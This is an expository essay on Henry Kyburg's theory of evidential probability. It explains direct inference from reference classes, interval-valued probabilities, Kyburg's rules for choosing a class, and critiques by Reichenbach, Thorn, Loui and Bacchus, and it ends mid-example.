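# Kyburg's direct inference from reference classes, and why conjunctions of point probabilities yield probability intervals

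## From the frequency in a class to the probability of a single case

Henry Kyburg (1928–2007), an American philosopher at the University of Rochester, worked for decades on how statistics bear on individual cases. On his theory, the probability of a statement about an individual (this patient will recover, this ball is red) comes from a known frequency in some class the individual belongs to. Philosophers call the step from the frequency to the individual *direct inference*, and the class the *reference class*. Kyburg's probabilities are intervals such as [0.6, 0.7], because people mostly know frequencies only approximately. He first called them epistemological probabilities. The later name is *evidential probability*, which *Evidential Probability* (1991) describes as an interval-valued measure of uncertainty for sentences, relative to a body of knowledge.

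In Kyburg's theory, two statements can each have an exact probability while their conjunction has only a range. This consequence, which can look like a mistake, follows from how a single statement gets its probability, so this section explains that first.

### One ball in an urn

An urn holds 100 balls numbered 1 to 100. A person knows that exactly 70 of them are red, but she knows of no connection between a ball's number and its color. What is the probability that ball 17 is red?

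Almost anyone would answer 0.7. But 0.7 is the proportion of red balls in the urn, and a single ball doesn't have a proportion. Ball 17 is either red or it isn't. Coins raise the same difficulty. People who identify probability with frequency will speak of the probability of heads in the class of coin tosses and refuse to speak of the probability of heads on the next toss, as Kyburg noted in *Objective Probability* (2013). (The year is that of its posting online. This and several other workshop papers by Kyburg go back to the 1980s.)

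Direct inference derives the probability of a single case from the frequency in a class. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, gives its usual form. A minor premise places an object c in a reference class R, and a major premise gives the frequency r with which members of R belong to a target class T. The conclusion is that the probability that c belongs to T is r. Here c is ball 17, R is the set of balls in the urn, T is the set of red things, and r is 0.7.

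Direct inference isn't deduction, because new information can undermine its conclusion even when its premises remain true. Suppose she learns that ball 17 is one of ten zinc balls in the urn, and that only two of those ten are red. Ball 17 is still in the urn, and 70 of the 100 balls are still red, but 0.7 is no longer a sensible probability for ball 17 being red. So direct inference needs a true frequency, a true statement of membership, and some reason to use this class and not another.

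### Reichenbach's rule

Hans Reichenbach held that all probability is frequency, so he had to account for the probability of a single case. In *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, he treated every probability as a relation between two classes, the reference class and an "attribute class" of things that have the property in question (the *target property*). "The probability of a six is 1/6" is then short for "If someone casts the die, the probability of a six is 1/6."

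Reichenbach raised the obvious objection himself in "Probability and Induction", a chapter of his book *Experience and Prediction* (1938). A physician tells us that a friend with tuberculosis will probably die. The physician's figures come from other patients, and our friend may be among the few who recover. We want to know what will happen to him, so why should the other patients matter?

Reichenbach conceded that the frequency is not a fact about the friend, but he defended relying on it as a policy. People have to act before they know the truth, so they treat some statements, which he called *posits*, as true without proof. Someone who always posits the more frequent outcome will be right more often in the long run than someone who doesn't, and the frequency gives the posit a rating, which he called its *weight*. His example is a creditor who needs money today and sells his claim on a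 debtor at a price that depends on how probable it is that the debtor will pay. The events in the long run don't have to be similar. Ringing a doorbell, posting a letter and waiting for a tram can all go into one series. In the later lecture he was blunter, calling single-case probability a "fictitious property" that we transfer from the class to the individual because doing so leads to successful behavior.

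The class still has to be chosen. To estimate the chance that a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis will die, a physician could use the death rate among men of forty or the death rate among people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach thought the choice obvious: "We take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics." Here that would be men of forty with tuberculosis. A cautious physician will take an X-ray and narrow the class again. One can ignore a narrower class only if the frequency in it is the same, as it would be for patients whose names begin with the same letter.

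He argued for this as follows. If half the members of a class A have property B, anyone who bets on B every time wins half the bets. But if A divides into two equal parts, with B at a frequency of 1/4 in the first and 3/4 in the second, anyone who bets against B in the first part and on B in the second wins three-quarters of the bets.

The argument is sound if the frequencies in the parts are known, since using them can't lower the success rate and will often raise it. But the rule also requires the statistics to be "reliable", and Reichenbach didn't say how good they have to be. The narrowest class contains only this patient, and its death rate is 0 or 1, but no one knows which. Somewhere between that class and the whole population, the statistics stop being reliable. A worse problem is that the rule can fail to pick out any class. Suppose a hospital has a death rate for tubercular patients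 and another for men of forty, but none for tubercular men of forty. Neither of the first two classes is narrower than the other, so the rule can't choose between them.

Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* (2012) restates the rule in terms of defeasible reasons, which are reasons that further information can cancel. Justified belief in the frequency of T in R, together with c's membership of R, gives a defeasible reason to take that frequency as the probability that c is T. Information that c also belongs to a subset of R with a different frequency of T cancels this reason. This handles the zinc balls but not the hospital case, where neither class is a subset of the other.

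### The reference class problem

Every individual belongs to many classes, and the frequencies in them differ, so the individual seems to have either many probabilities or none. John Venn described this *reference class problem* in the nineteenth century. It appears to be a problem for frequentists in particular, since they tied probability to classes.

Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that nearly everyone has to deal with the reference class problem, whatever they take probability to be. Some philosophers take it to be a propensity, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce certain outcomes. They have to say what type of set-up is involved, since a toss of a coin is also a toss of this coin, by this hand, from this height. Others take probability to be the degree to which evidence supports a statement, and they have to say which evidence. Subjectivists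 who ask only that degrees of belief be coherent avoid the problem, but Hájek objected that their theory places almost no constraint on what anyone should believe about the patient. If they add that beliefs ought to follow known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. Hájek concluded that probability is fundamentally conditional, always the probability of one thing given another. This removes the puzzle about what *the* probability is, but anyone making a decision still has to choose which condition to use.

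Kyburg had made a similar complaint about subjectivism two decades earlier. The basic Bayesian view allows any coherent assignment of probabilities. Kyburg (1988) objected in *In Defence of Intervals* that rationality therefore rules out no decisions until someone adds a reason for preferring one assignment. He wanted a theory in which knowledge of the world excludes some actions even when it doesn't single out the best one.

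### Kyburg's definition

Kyburg kept Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes, but he treated the probability of "ball 17 is red" as a relation between that statement and a *body of knowledge* (the set of statements that an agent accepts), not as a fiction. The probability may change when the body of knowledge changes, but for a given body of knowledge only one answer is correct, whoever the agent is and whatever she feels. In *Objective Probability* Kyburg compared this to logic, where what follows from a set of premises doesn't depend on the interests of the person who accepts them.

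A statement S has the probability [p, q] relative to a body of knowledge K when the following four things hold, for some individual x and some classes Y and Z:

1. K contains the statement that S is true if and only if x is a Z.
2. K contains the statement that x is a Y.
3. K contains the statement that the proportion of Ys that are Zs lies between p and q.
4. x is a random member of Y with respect to Z, relative to K.

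Kyburg's example in *In Defence of Intervals* concerns an agent who knows that ball 14 is zinc and that between 60% and 70% of the zinc balls are red. She knows nothing else that bears on the ball's color. S is "ball 14 is red", which already has the right form, so condition 1 is trivial. Y is the set of zinc balls, Z is the set of red ones, and the probability of S is [0.6, 0.7].

Conditions 2 and 3 are the premises of an ordinary direct inference. The work is in the other two.

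### What "random" means here

For Kyburg, ball 14 is a random member of the zinc balls with respect to being red if nothing in the body of knowledge gives a better class than the zinc balls for judging its color. In most statistics, by contrast, the ball is random because of how it was drawn, such as by someone shaking the urn and picking without looking. Kyburg insisted that his model is of balls *in* an urn, not balls drawn from one, and nothing in it depends on equal chances of drawing.

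Either kind of randomness can occur without the other. If someone draws a ball by a fair lottery and then looks at it, the draw was random in the statistician's sense. But relative to what she now knows, the ball is not a random member of the urn with respect to color, because she can see its color. If a child instead picks ball 14 because 14 is her favorite number, there was no lottery, yet for anyone who knows of no link between numbers and colors, ball 14 is as random in Kyburg's sense as any other. Kyburg made the same point about coins. The probability that the fourteenth toss landed heads depends on what we know about the toss, such as whether anyone has made it yet and whether we have heard the result.

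*Objective Probability* turns this into a test, at first only for exact frequencies. We list every class that x belongs to according to K, with the frequency of Z in each. If two classes have different frequencies, we strike out both, unless K implies that one is part of the other, in which case we strike out only the wider one. The frequency in the classes that remain is the probability. For example, if 50% of the balls in an urn are red but 65% of its zinc balls are, we strike out the class of all balls in the urn, and the probability that a zinc ball is red is 0.65.

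Suppose the agent also knows that ball 14 is heavy and that 40% of the heavy balls are red. Because neither class is part of the other, both rows are removed. No rows remain, so "ball 14 is red" has no probability. The same problem arose in the hospital example, and Kyburg counted it as a defect.

Kyburg fixed this by letting the frequencies be intervals. Two classes now disagree only when their intervals *conflict*, meaning that neither interval contains the other. [0.6, 0.7] conflicts with [0.3, 0.5] but not with [0.5, 0.8], which is only less precise. This mostly achieves what he wanted, but a class about which the agent knows nothing has the interval [0, 1], which contains every other interval and so conflicts with none of them. The definition alone would therefore allow both [0.6, 0.7] and [0, 1] as the probability that ball 14 is red. Kyburg's full set of selection rules includes the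 rule needed to prefer the narrower interval. He said in the paper that the simple version was incomplete and pointed to his 1983 article, *The Reference Class*, for the general definition. That article was meant to fix the system in his 1974 book, *The Logical Foundations of Statistical Inference*, which he admitted made it hard to be sure in an actual example that one had found the right class.

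### Statements that stand or fall together

Condition 1 requires only that the agent know that S has the same truth value as the statement from which it gets its probability. The two statements needn't mean the same thing, and neither has to logically entail the other.

Suppose Sally has decided to toss a coin this evening and go to the movies if and only if it lands heads. There are plenty of statistics on coin tosses but none on Sally's evenings. An agent who knows her plan knows that "Sally will go to the movies" and "the coin will land heads" are both true or both false, so the first statement gets the probability of the second, about a half. Kyburg mentions this sort of case in another paper from the same period, *Knowledge and Uncertainty* (2013), where he calls the link between the class and the statement "accidental".

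The agent should give the same probability to Sally going to the movies and the coin landing heads, because she knows that either both will happen or neither will. Otherwise, she could accept a pair of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose she gave the movies a probability of [0.8, 0.9] and heads a probability of [0.1, 0.2]. She could then think it reasonable to pay 85 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Sally goes, and to sell for 15 cents a ticket that costs her a dollar if the coin lands heads. She would know beforehand that the two payoffs cancel, leaving her down 70 cents whatever happens.

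The equivalence condition allows Kyburg to claim that every statement has a probability based on statistics. *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (2013) lists first among its conclusions that, if we accept this condition, we can apply statistical knowledge to many more statements than one would expect. For example, "Ball 3 is heavier than ball 8" is equivalent to the statement that the pair (ball 3, ball 8) belongs to the set of pairs in which the first member is heavier than the second, even though the original sentence doesn't seem to place one individual in a class. So pairs and triples can be individuals too, and sets of pairs can be reference classes.

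Frequencies also apply to events that people call unique. Kyburg argued this in *Objective Probability* with the example of whether a friend, Sam, will be at home tonight. He was opposing the view that frequencies suit coins while everything else needs personal judgment. Tonight will happen only once, but so will any particular toss of a coin, and both belong to kinds of event. Someone who has known Sam for years knows roughly how often he goes out on a weeknight, and that he is more likely to go out when a good Western is in town. This knowledge is less precise than what we know about coins, so the probability interval will be wider.

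An agent who knows nothing more about the proportion still knows that it lies between 0 and 1, so the statement has the probability [0, 1]. Kyburg can therefore say that every statement has a probability. The interval [0, 1] gives no information about the statement, but it does show that the agent is ignorant. A probability of 0.5 would not show this, because an agent who has watched ten thousand tosses of a fair coin would assign the same number to heads.

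The equivalence condition makes the right reference class harder to find. Each equivalent statement brings its own individual and its own reference classes, and the search has to cover them all, even though their frequencies may disagree. Kyburg called his own view "computationally horrendous" for reasons of this kind. Loui (2013), in *Computing Reference Classes*, described a first implementation of the rules and promised a frank account of how much of the system can be computed effectively and how much is "philosophical fat".

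### Why intervals, and when a point

In the opening example, the agent knew that exactly 70 of the 100 balls were red. Condition 3 then holds with p and q both equal to 0.7, and the probability is [0.7, 0.7], a *point probability*. Kyburg regarded such exact statistics as extreme and unrealistic. Outside textbook urn problems, people infer from a sample that the proportion lies somewhere in a range, and these approximate statistics give an interval.

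We can picture that as a set of urns. An agent who knows that between 60 and 70 of the 100 balls in an urn are red knows that the urn is one of eleven kinds, with anywhere from 60 to 70 red balls. The urn has one definite proportion of red balls, and the width of the interval measures how far the agent is from knowing it.

A Bayesian would spread a probability over the eleven kinds and take the average. Kyburg thought this assumed knowledge where there was none, and *Knowledge and Uncertainty* gives a calculation that supports him. If you have no evidence, but give a probability of 0.01 to the first ball being purple and 0.02 to the second being purple given that the first is, and you treat the order of the balls as irrelevant, then you are committed to being 99% sure that no more than 11% of the balls will be purple in the infinitely long run.

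Let θ be the long-run proportion of purple balls. Your two judgments fix its mean at 0.01 and the mean of its square at 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so its variance is 0.0002 − 0.01² = 0.0001. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a quantity differs from its mean by at least a given distance is at most its variance divided by the square of that distance. For a distance of 0.1, the chance is at most 0.0001 / 0.1² = 0.01, or 1%.

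The first judgment alone commits you to being at least 98% sure, before you have seen any balls, that fewer than half of them are purple. This is because a quantity that can't be negative and has a mean of 0.01 has a probability of at most 0.01 / 0.5, or 2%, of reaching 0.5. A Bayesian can fairly reply that 0.02 was a poor choice and that someone with no evidence should learn faster from the first purple ball, but changing that number doesn't remove the commitment.

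Another standard complaint is that an interval replaces one suspiciously sharp number with two. Kyburg answered that any fuzzier representation needs even more numbers. That is true but somewhat beside the point, since the complaint is about where the sharp endpoints come from. His account of acceptance offers a better answer. The statement "between 60% and 70% of the zinc balls are red" enters the body of knowledge because it is probable enough on the evidence, and how probable is enough depends on the stakes. If Sam and Sally each have $100 in single dollars, the longest odds they can bet at are 99 to 1, so a probability above 0.99 is as good as certainty between them. The endpoints of an interval are sharp because the agent has accepted a sharp statement. Even a precise-looking interval leaves out the small chance that the accepted statement is false.

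### What the interval tells an agent to do

In Kyburg's account, the interval [0.6, 0.7] for "ball 14 is red" is both a claim about the world and a limit on what a rational agent may do. The claim is that the proportion of red balls among the zinc ones is between 0.6 and 0.7 inclusive. Kyburg preferred to describe the limit in terms of tickets rather than degrees of belief, because he doubted that people have degrees of belief that numbers could measure.

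The agent should pay no more than $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 if ball 14 is red, and she should sell such a ticket for no less than $0.60. Suppose there are 1,000 zinc balls and she trades a ticket on every one. If she buys at $0.75 each, she spends $750 and gets back at most $700. If she sells at $0.55 each, she collects $550 and pays out at least $600. She can tell that she would lose money either way without knowing the true proportion of red balls.

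Her knowledge doesn't settle whether a ticket priced between $0.60 and $0.70 is a good buy. At $0.65, for example, that depends on which of the possible urns is the real one, and Kyburg said we have no ground for calling her irrational, whatever she decides. She would still be foolish to buy one ticket at $0.70 and at the same moment sell another at $0.60, because she would lose ten cents. But Kyburg pointed out that this loss is certain and has nothing to do with uncertainty.

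People who want a theory of probability to rank every option will find this unsatisfying. Kyburg was willing to accept that rationality alone might only rule out the clearly worse options, leaving other considerations to decide among the rest. The width of the interval therefore matters in practice. A point probability of 0.7 fixes a single fair price for the ticket, 70 cents, while the interval [0.6, 0.7] allows any price from 60 to 70 cents, and [0, 1] allows any price from nothing to a dollar.

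### Joining two statements

The probability of a statement's negation can be found from the same reference class. If between 60% and 70% of the zinc balls are red, then between 30% and 40% of them are not, so "ball 14 is not red" has the probability [0.3, 0.4]. In general, if a statement has the probability [p, q], its negation has the probability [1 − q, 1 − p], which is a single point whenever [p, q] is.

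Conjunction is different, because the frequencies of two properties generally don't determine how often they occur together. In the urn of 100 balls, suppose the agent knows that exactly 70 are red and exactly 60 are light, meaning that they weigh less than half a kilogram. She knows nothing else about ball 17. "Ball 17 is red" then has the probability [0.7, 0.7], and "ball 17 is light" has [0.6, 0.6]. "Ball 17 is red and ball 17 is light" is equivalent to "ball 17 belongs to the set of balls that are both", so by Kyburg's definition its probability should come from the frequency of red, light balls in some suitable class. But she has only counted the red balls and the light balls, not the balls that are both.

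Reichenbach had noticed that, in his probability logic, the probabilities of two sentences do not determine the probability of their conjunction. Calculating it also requires the probability of one sentence given the other, which he described as a degree of coupling between them. The agent at the urn doesn't have this conditional probability and so can't calculate a single probability for the conjunction.

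## How Kyburg's rules choose the reference class

The agent at the urn can draw different conclusions about whether ball 17 is both red and light, depending on which reference classes she may use. Kyburg first published rules for choosing a class in 1961 and kept revising them for decades.

### When two statistics disagree

The rules for discarding a statistic apply only when two intervals conflict, meaning that neither contains the other. In Loui's example, the New York Mets are about to play at home, with Dwight Gooden pitching and Keith Hernandez batting. Suppose the agent knows that the Mets win between 30% and 50% of their home games, but knows nothing about home games in which both men play. The interval for this narrower class is [0, 1], which contains [0.3, 0.5]. The two intervals don't conflict, so the agent uses the statistic for all home games, and the probability of a win is [0.3,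 0.5].

Now suppose the interval is [0.4, 0.8] for home games and [0.1, 0.6] for home games in which both men play. These intervals overlap, but neither contains the other, so they conflict. She therefore uses the second, narrower class, and the probability of a win is [0.1, 0.6]. She doesn't take the overlap, [0.4, 0.6], because the two intervals describe different sets of games. The Mets could win 70% of their home games and only 20% of those in which both men play.

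Loui explained that nested intervals are supposed to indicate agreement. If all the agent knows about the narrower class is compatible with every value she allows for the wider one, she has no evidence that the narrower class is different, so she may as well use the wider class's more precise interval.

Oddly, these rules can widen an interval when someone learns more. Suppose the interval is [0.3, 0.5] for home games and [0.3, 1] for home games with both men. The second interval contains the first, so the probability of a win is [0.3, 0.5]. Then she learns that the Mets win at least 31% of the home games with both men. The narrower class now has the interval [0.31, 1], which conflicts with [0.3, 0.5], so the probability of a win becomes [0.31, 1]. The top of her interval has risen from 0.5 to 1, although she hasn't learned that the two classes differ, since the Mets might win exactly 40%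 of the games in each.

### Three reasons to discard a statistic

In *The Reference Class* (1983), Kyburg fixed technical faults in his 1974 book, simplified the definition of randomness and set out an orderly framework for choosing a class. He also used the new definition to resolve puzzles that the critics Spielman and Harper had raised the year before. Loui considered the 1974 book the complete presentation but found the 1983 paper more cogent.

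The reasoning is easier to follow in Kyburg's *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (1988), where he started with exact frequencies and gave three principles for treating a statistic as irrelevant.

The *subset principle* is Reichenbach's preference for the narrower reference class. If half the balls in a room are black, but ball 18 is in urn A, where 80% are black, the agent uses 80% as the probability that ball 18 is black.

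Kyburg worded the principle more broadly than this example needs, because the same question can be about objects or about events. Suppose somebody chooses balls from the room, and half of all such choosings produce a black ball. Ball 18 comes from urn A, but the balls in urn A are not a subset of the choosings, since a ball isn't a choosing. The agent may set aside the figure for choosings only if she also knows that 80% of the choosings from urn A produce a black ball. That might be false, because the black balls in urn A could all be at the bottom, where nobody reaches.

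The *Bayesian principle* covers a case in which the better reference class isn't a subset of the competing class. A room holds 100 balls, 50 of them black, in ten urns. Nine of the urns each hold four black balls and one white ball. The tenth holds the remaining 55 balls, 14 of them black. If the agent knows only that ball 18 is in the room, the probability that it is black is 0.5.

But suppose she knows that somebody picked an urn at random, then picked a ball at random from that urn, and got ball 18. Nine times in ten, this procedure leads to an urn in which 80% of the balls are black. One time in ten, it leads to the urn in which 14 out of 55 are black. The frequency of black balls is therefore

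0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 14/55 ≈ 0.745.

In 550 typical trials, 55 with each urn, the nine small urns yield 396 black balls and the large urn yields 14, for a total of 410. The large urn holds more than half the balls in the room, so it lowers the overall proportion of black balls in the room to 0.5, but the procedure selects it no more often than any other urn.

Each trial produces a pair, an urn and a ball, but the 0.5 is the frequency of black balls in the room. A set of pairs can't be a subset of a set of balls, so Kyburg restated the 0.5 in terms of pairs too. If we pair every urn with every ball, whether or not the ball is in that urn, we get 1,000 pairs, and the ball is black in half of them. The pairs that the procedure can produce are a subset of these 1,000, so the preference for the narrower class applies and the agent may ignore the 0.5.

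Kyburg did not mention that the agent needs to know how the ball was selected, as well as what is in the urns. There are exactly 100 pairs of an urn and a ball in that urn, and the ball is black in 50 of them, so counting those pairs gives 0.5 again. The figure of 0.745 comes from a run of trials in which every urn comes up equally often.

Kyburg chose the name because 0.9 and 0.1 act as prior probabilities here, and 0.8 and 14/55 as conditional ones. All four are known frequencies. He thought that ordinary generalizations often have this structure. We say that mammals bear live young, although half of all mammals never give birth. We mean that in almost every species, the females that reproduce bear live young. Each species corresponds to an urn, and the platypus corresponds to an unusual one.

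The *supersample principle* concerns inferences from a sample to a population. If the agent has drawn 100 balls from an urn, she shouldn't estimate the proportion of red ones from only the first ten. Kyburg called this in a sense the dual of the subset principle, since the larger set now takes precedence. Here the individual is the sample itself, and its reference class is the set of all samples of that size. Most samples resemble the population, and larger ones do so more reliably. If half the balls are red and she puts each one back after drawing it, the proportion of red is within 0.1 of the true proportion in about 66% of ten-ball samples and about 96% of 100-ball samples.

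Kyburg believed these principles were enough when the agent knows a frequency either exactly or not at all, although he allowed that someone might find an example that needed another principle. For approximate knowledge, he added the definition of conflict by nesting and a preference for the narrower interval.

### Richness, specificity and strength

Later versions of the theory apply three rules in a fixed order. They depend on the difference between a marginal distribution, which gives the frequency of one property without regard to any other, and a full joint distribution, which gives the frequency of every combination of the properties in question. Teng and Wheeler, in *Robustness of Evidential Probability*, state the rules in a form that we can follow as a procedure:

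1. Collect the candidates, including those that come from equivalent statements.
2. *Richness*: if two candidates conflict, and one comes from a marginal distribution while the other comes from the full joint distribution, discard the marginal one.
3. *Specificity*: if two of the remaining candidates conflict, and the agent knows that one class is part of the other, discard the statistic for the wider class.
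4. *Strength*: if the intervals that remain are nested, use the narrowest. If some of them still conflict, use the shortest interval that covers a suitable group of them.

In the room with the urns, suppose the agent also knows that Ann drew ball 18 and that between 60% and 70% of her trials produce a black ball. Ann drew ball 18 on a Friday, but the agent has no data on how often her Friday trials produce a black ball.

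| Class | Interval for "black" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Balls in the room | [0.5, 0.5] | Richness removes it |
| All trials (urn, then ball) | [0.745, 0.745] | Specificity removes it |
| Ann's trials | [0.6, 0.7] | Strength selects it |
| Ann's Friday trials | [0, 1] | Remains, but is wider |

The figure for the room is marginal because it ignores the urns, and it conflicts with the figure for the trials. Richness therefore removes it, as the Bayesian principle did in 1988. Ann's trials are a subset of all trials, and their interval conflicts with the general figure of 0.745, so specificity removes the general figure. One of the two remaining intervals contains the other, and the probability that ball 18 is black is [0.6, 0.7].

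The order of the rules matters because a statistic removed by richness can't then be used to remove another by specificity. Teng and Wheeler state that the complete procedure always gives a single, consistent answer. This is an improvement on the 1974 system, although the answer may still be a bad one.

Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Logics and Probabilistic Networks*, give the same rules and call strength controversial. Richness and specificity favor a statistic because it takes account of more of what the agent knows about the individual, whereas strength favors a statistic because it is precise. Preferring precision seems harmless when the alternative is [0, 1], but suppose the agent knew that at least 60% of Ann's Friday trials produce a black ball. The interval for Friday trials, [0.6, 1], contains the interval for all Ann's trials, [0.6, 0.7], so the agent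 would still use the latter, even though every Friday ball might be black.

Conflicts between classes that merely overlap are harder to resolve. *A Modification to Evidential Probability* (Murtezaoğlu, 2013) describes them as a problem for Kyburg's system that both Loui and Kyburg had tried to solve in several ways.

### What Loui's program found costly

Loui's program, written in the mid-1980s, starts with the candidate that has the narrowest interval and compares it with every candidate that conflicts with it. If there is a reason to prefer it to each of these, usually that its class is a subset of theirs, its interval is the probability. Otherwise the program moves on to the next narrowest. To save work, the program also discards any candidate that loses a comparison, since that candidate can't be the answer.

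Checking whether two intervals conflict takes little computation. Most of the computing time went into finding the classes to which an individual belongs and proving that one class is a subset of another. Loui's version tried to prove these relations one at a time and attempted too many proofs. He concluded that it would be better to start from the individual and work outward through the known inclusions, because each step then reveals both a candidate class and which classes are wider.

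He also found Kyburg's set-theoretic language much richer than necessary. In practice, it was easier to give a complicated class a simple name and enter its relations to other classes by hand than to have the program derive them from a definition. He proposed a stripped-down language in which one class counts as part of another only if this is clear from its name, as with "home games with Gooden" and "home games". Following chains of equivalent statements was convenient but not necessary for the program, even though it matters so much to Kyburg's claim that every statement has a probability.

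Loui wrote that the system "does not have much locality", a difficulty that would remain in any language. A fact from anywhere in the body of knowledge can change which class is right, so a program can't do much of the work in advance. He thought the system was promising for tasks such as diagnosis, where mistakes matter more than speed. The work continued at Rochester, and *An Evidential Probability Shell* (Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg, 1990) provided a user's manual for a later program.

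### Does a narrower class make for better predictions?

Kyburg saw his three principles as spelling out the demand to use all one's evidence. Rudolf Carnap's version of that demand says that a person's probability for a statement should equal her prior probability for it given everything she has since learned. Thorn pointed out in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* that this doesn't by itself favor narrower classes. Suppose 60% of a class have some property, 90% of a subclass have it, and c is in the subclass. Carnap's principle requires the agent to take all of this into account, but it doesn't require her prior probability that c has the property, given this information, to be 0.9.

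Thorn argued from accuracy instead. In the urn of 100 balls, 70 are red and ten are zinc, but only two of the zinc balls are red. An agent who can tell which balls are zinc has to give each ball a credence (a degree of belief) that it is red. Her Brier penalty for each ball is the squared difference between her credence and the truth, which is 1 if the ball is red and 0 otherwise. If she gives all ten zinc balls a credence of 0.7, her total penalty for them is 2 × 0.3² + 8 × 0.7² = 4.1. With a credence of 0.2, it is 2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2² = 1.6.

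In general, if a proportion f of a class is red and she gives every member the credence r, her average penalty is

f(1 − r)² + (1 − f)r² = f(1 − f) + (r − f)²,

which is smallest when r = f. Thorn proved that the same holds for every *proper* scoring rule. A rule is proper if someone whose probability for a statement is f can never expect a better score by announcing some other number. When she announces one number for every member of a class, her average score is exactly the score that such a person would expect, so f does best again.

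The comparison is only with policies that give the same credence to things the agent can't tell apart. An agent who knew every ball's color would do better. Thorn argued that the result holds even if some balls matter more than others, perhaps because the agent is more likely to meet them, since it holds within each of the narrowest classes she can distinguish. If she can recognize the balls that matter more, they have a class of their own, and the frequency in that class is the best credence for them.

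Thorn acknowledged the limits of the argument. It requires exact frequencies for all the classes, and it concerns the total score over a whole population or the expected score for a randomly selected member, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular ball. It also depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the plain distance from the truth, a credence of 0.2 for each of the ten zinc balls gives a total penalty of 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2 = 3.2, while a credence of 0 gives only 2. The argument therefore gives someone who finds that scoring rule natural no reason to follow the frequency in this case.

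Requiring exact frequencies excludes the cases for which Kyburg needed the strength rule. Thorn had already argued in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* that earlier treatments of uninformative frequencies give wrong answers in some cases, and he had proposed a modification of Kyburg's treatment. In the later article, he estimated the frequency in the narrower class from the frequency in the wider one.

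Thorn's example is Bill, one of the ten soldiers in the command unit of Company B. The company has 100 soldiers, 25 of whom are non-commissioned officers (NCOs). The command unit contains either two or three NCOs, but the agent doesn't know which. Thorn's method treats the unit as one of the ten-member subsets of the company that contain two or three NCOs, and counts how many contain each number. It then averages the frequencies 0.2 and 0.3, weighted by those counts. The ratio of subsets with two NCOs to subsets with three is 51 to 46, so the expected frequency is about 0.247. (Thorn's figure, 0.2485, is slightly off.) If the agent knows nothing about the command unit, the method gives 0.25, the frequency of NCOs in the whole company.

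Kyburg's rules also give 0.25 for Bill, because [0.2, 0.3] contains 0.25. The methods differ when the intervals are close to conflicting. If the agent knows only that the command unit has at least two NCOs, its interval is [0.2, 1], and Kyburg's rules still give 0.25. If she learns that it has at least three, the interval becomes [0.3, 1], which conflicts with 0.25, so Kyburg's rules now give [0.3, 1]. Thorn's method avoids this jump, giving about 0.30 in the first case and about 0.36 in the second.

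Thorn's method requires the agent to treat a command unit like any other group of ten soldiers, even though armies fill command units by rank. She also has to average over possible frequencies, which Kyburg refused to do in his example with eleven kinds of urn. Thorn's weights are less arbitrary than a Bayesian prior because they come from counting subsets, not from personal opinion. But the resulting probability is still more precise than anything she knows about the command unit.

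### Is one class ever enough?

Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues argued in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (1996) that selecting a single reference class is inadequate as a general method, however good the selection rules are.

The first difficulty is that some classes are bogus. Eric has jaundice, and 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. But Eric also belongs to the class made up of himself and all the jaundiced patients who don't have hepatitis. If there are 200 of those patients, at most one of the class's 201 members has hepatitis. This class is narrower than the class of jaundiced patients and its statistics are precise, so preferring the more specific class would give Eric almost no chance of hepatitis.

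According to Bacchus and colleagues, Kyburg and John Pollock, who developed another theory of direct inference, both dealt with this by excluding "either this or that" classes. Kyburg admitted that the restriction doesn't fully remove the problem, and it also excludes useful information. For example, Tay-Sachs disease occurs in two populations, Jews of eastern European descent and French Canadians from a certain area. A doctor might know that 2% of babies in the two populations combined have the disease, without having a figure for either population. The restriction would prevent her from using the 2% figure, because the combined population is an either-or class.

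Preferring the more specific class can also lead to useless answers. If between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, and between 0% and 99% of magpies do, it seems silly to answer [0, 0.99] for a particular magpie. Bacchus and colleagues acknowledged that Kyburg's strength rule gives the sensible answer, [0.7, 0.8]. But they thought that most real cases involve classes that overlap without one containing the other. Suppose Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. We know that 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease, but we have no figure for people with both. They reported that Kyburg's system gives [0, 1] for Fred's probability of heart disease, which doesn't help anyone decide how to treat him.

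They also objected that Kyburg uses known equivalences between statements but ignores one-way implications. Suppose Sally will certainly go to the movies if a coin lands heads, and may go even if it doesn't. The probability that she goes should be at least a half. But "the coin lands heads" and "Sally goes to the movies" aren't equivalent, so under Kyburg's rules the statistics on coin tosses aren't candidates for determining the probability that she goes.

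The example of Fred is less damaging to the later rules, since the strength rule with covers gives [0.09, 0.15] if these are the only figures. A single class can also combine a lot of information. In the room with the urns, the frequency of 0.745 depends on the contents of every urn and the method of choosing the ball. Bacchus and colleagues conceded that relying on one "local" piece of information can be very efficient. But Loui's experience suggests that Kyburg's method lacks this advantage, because finding the right class may require searching everything the agent knows.

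The bogus classes are a more serious problem. Every rule in the procedure is meant for a list of candidates that contains only proper classes, and the rules of richness, specificity and strength can't distinguish the class of jaundiced patients from the class built around Eric. Bacchus and colleagues proposed doing without reference classes and treating every possible world compatible with the agent's knowledge as equally likely.

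### One prediction or many

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that the problem of choosing a class shrinks as the number of predictions grows. Hospitals and insurers, for example, make predictions about thousands of people.

Kyburg's rules begin with single cases, such as whether a particular man is an attendant. At the Cosmos Club in Washington, a white woman handed the black historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black, and few of its members were. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and Franklin, a member, did not. The specificity rule gives the right answer because it uses the narrower class of black men at the club who were not in uniform, none of whom were attendants.

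Their other case is harder. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only ten paid. Ten of them are former Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three are Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout there. The probability that he failed to pay is 0.99 if we go by the whole crowd, 0.1 if we go by the Scouts and about 0.33 if we go by the Canadians. Specificity rules out the whole crowd as the reference class but doesn't settle whether to use the Scouts or the Canadians.

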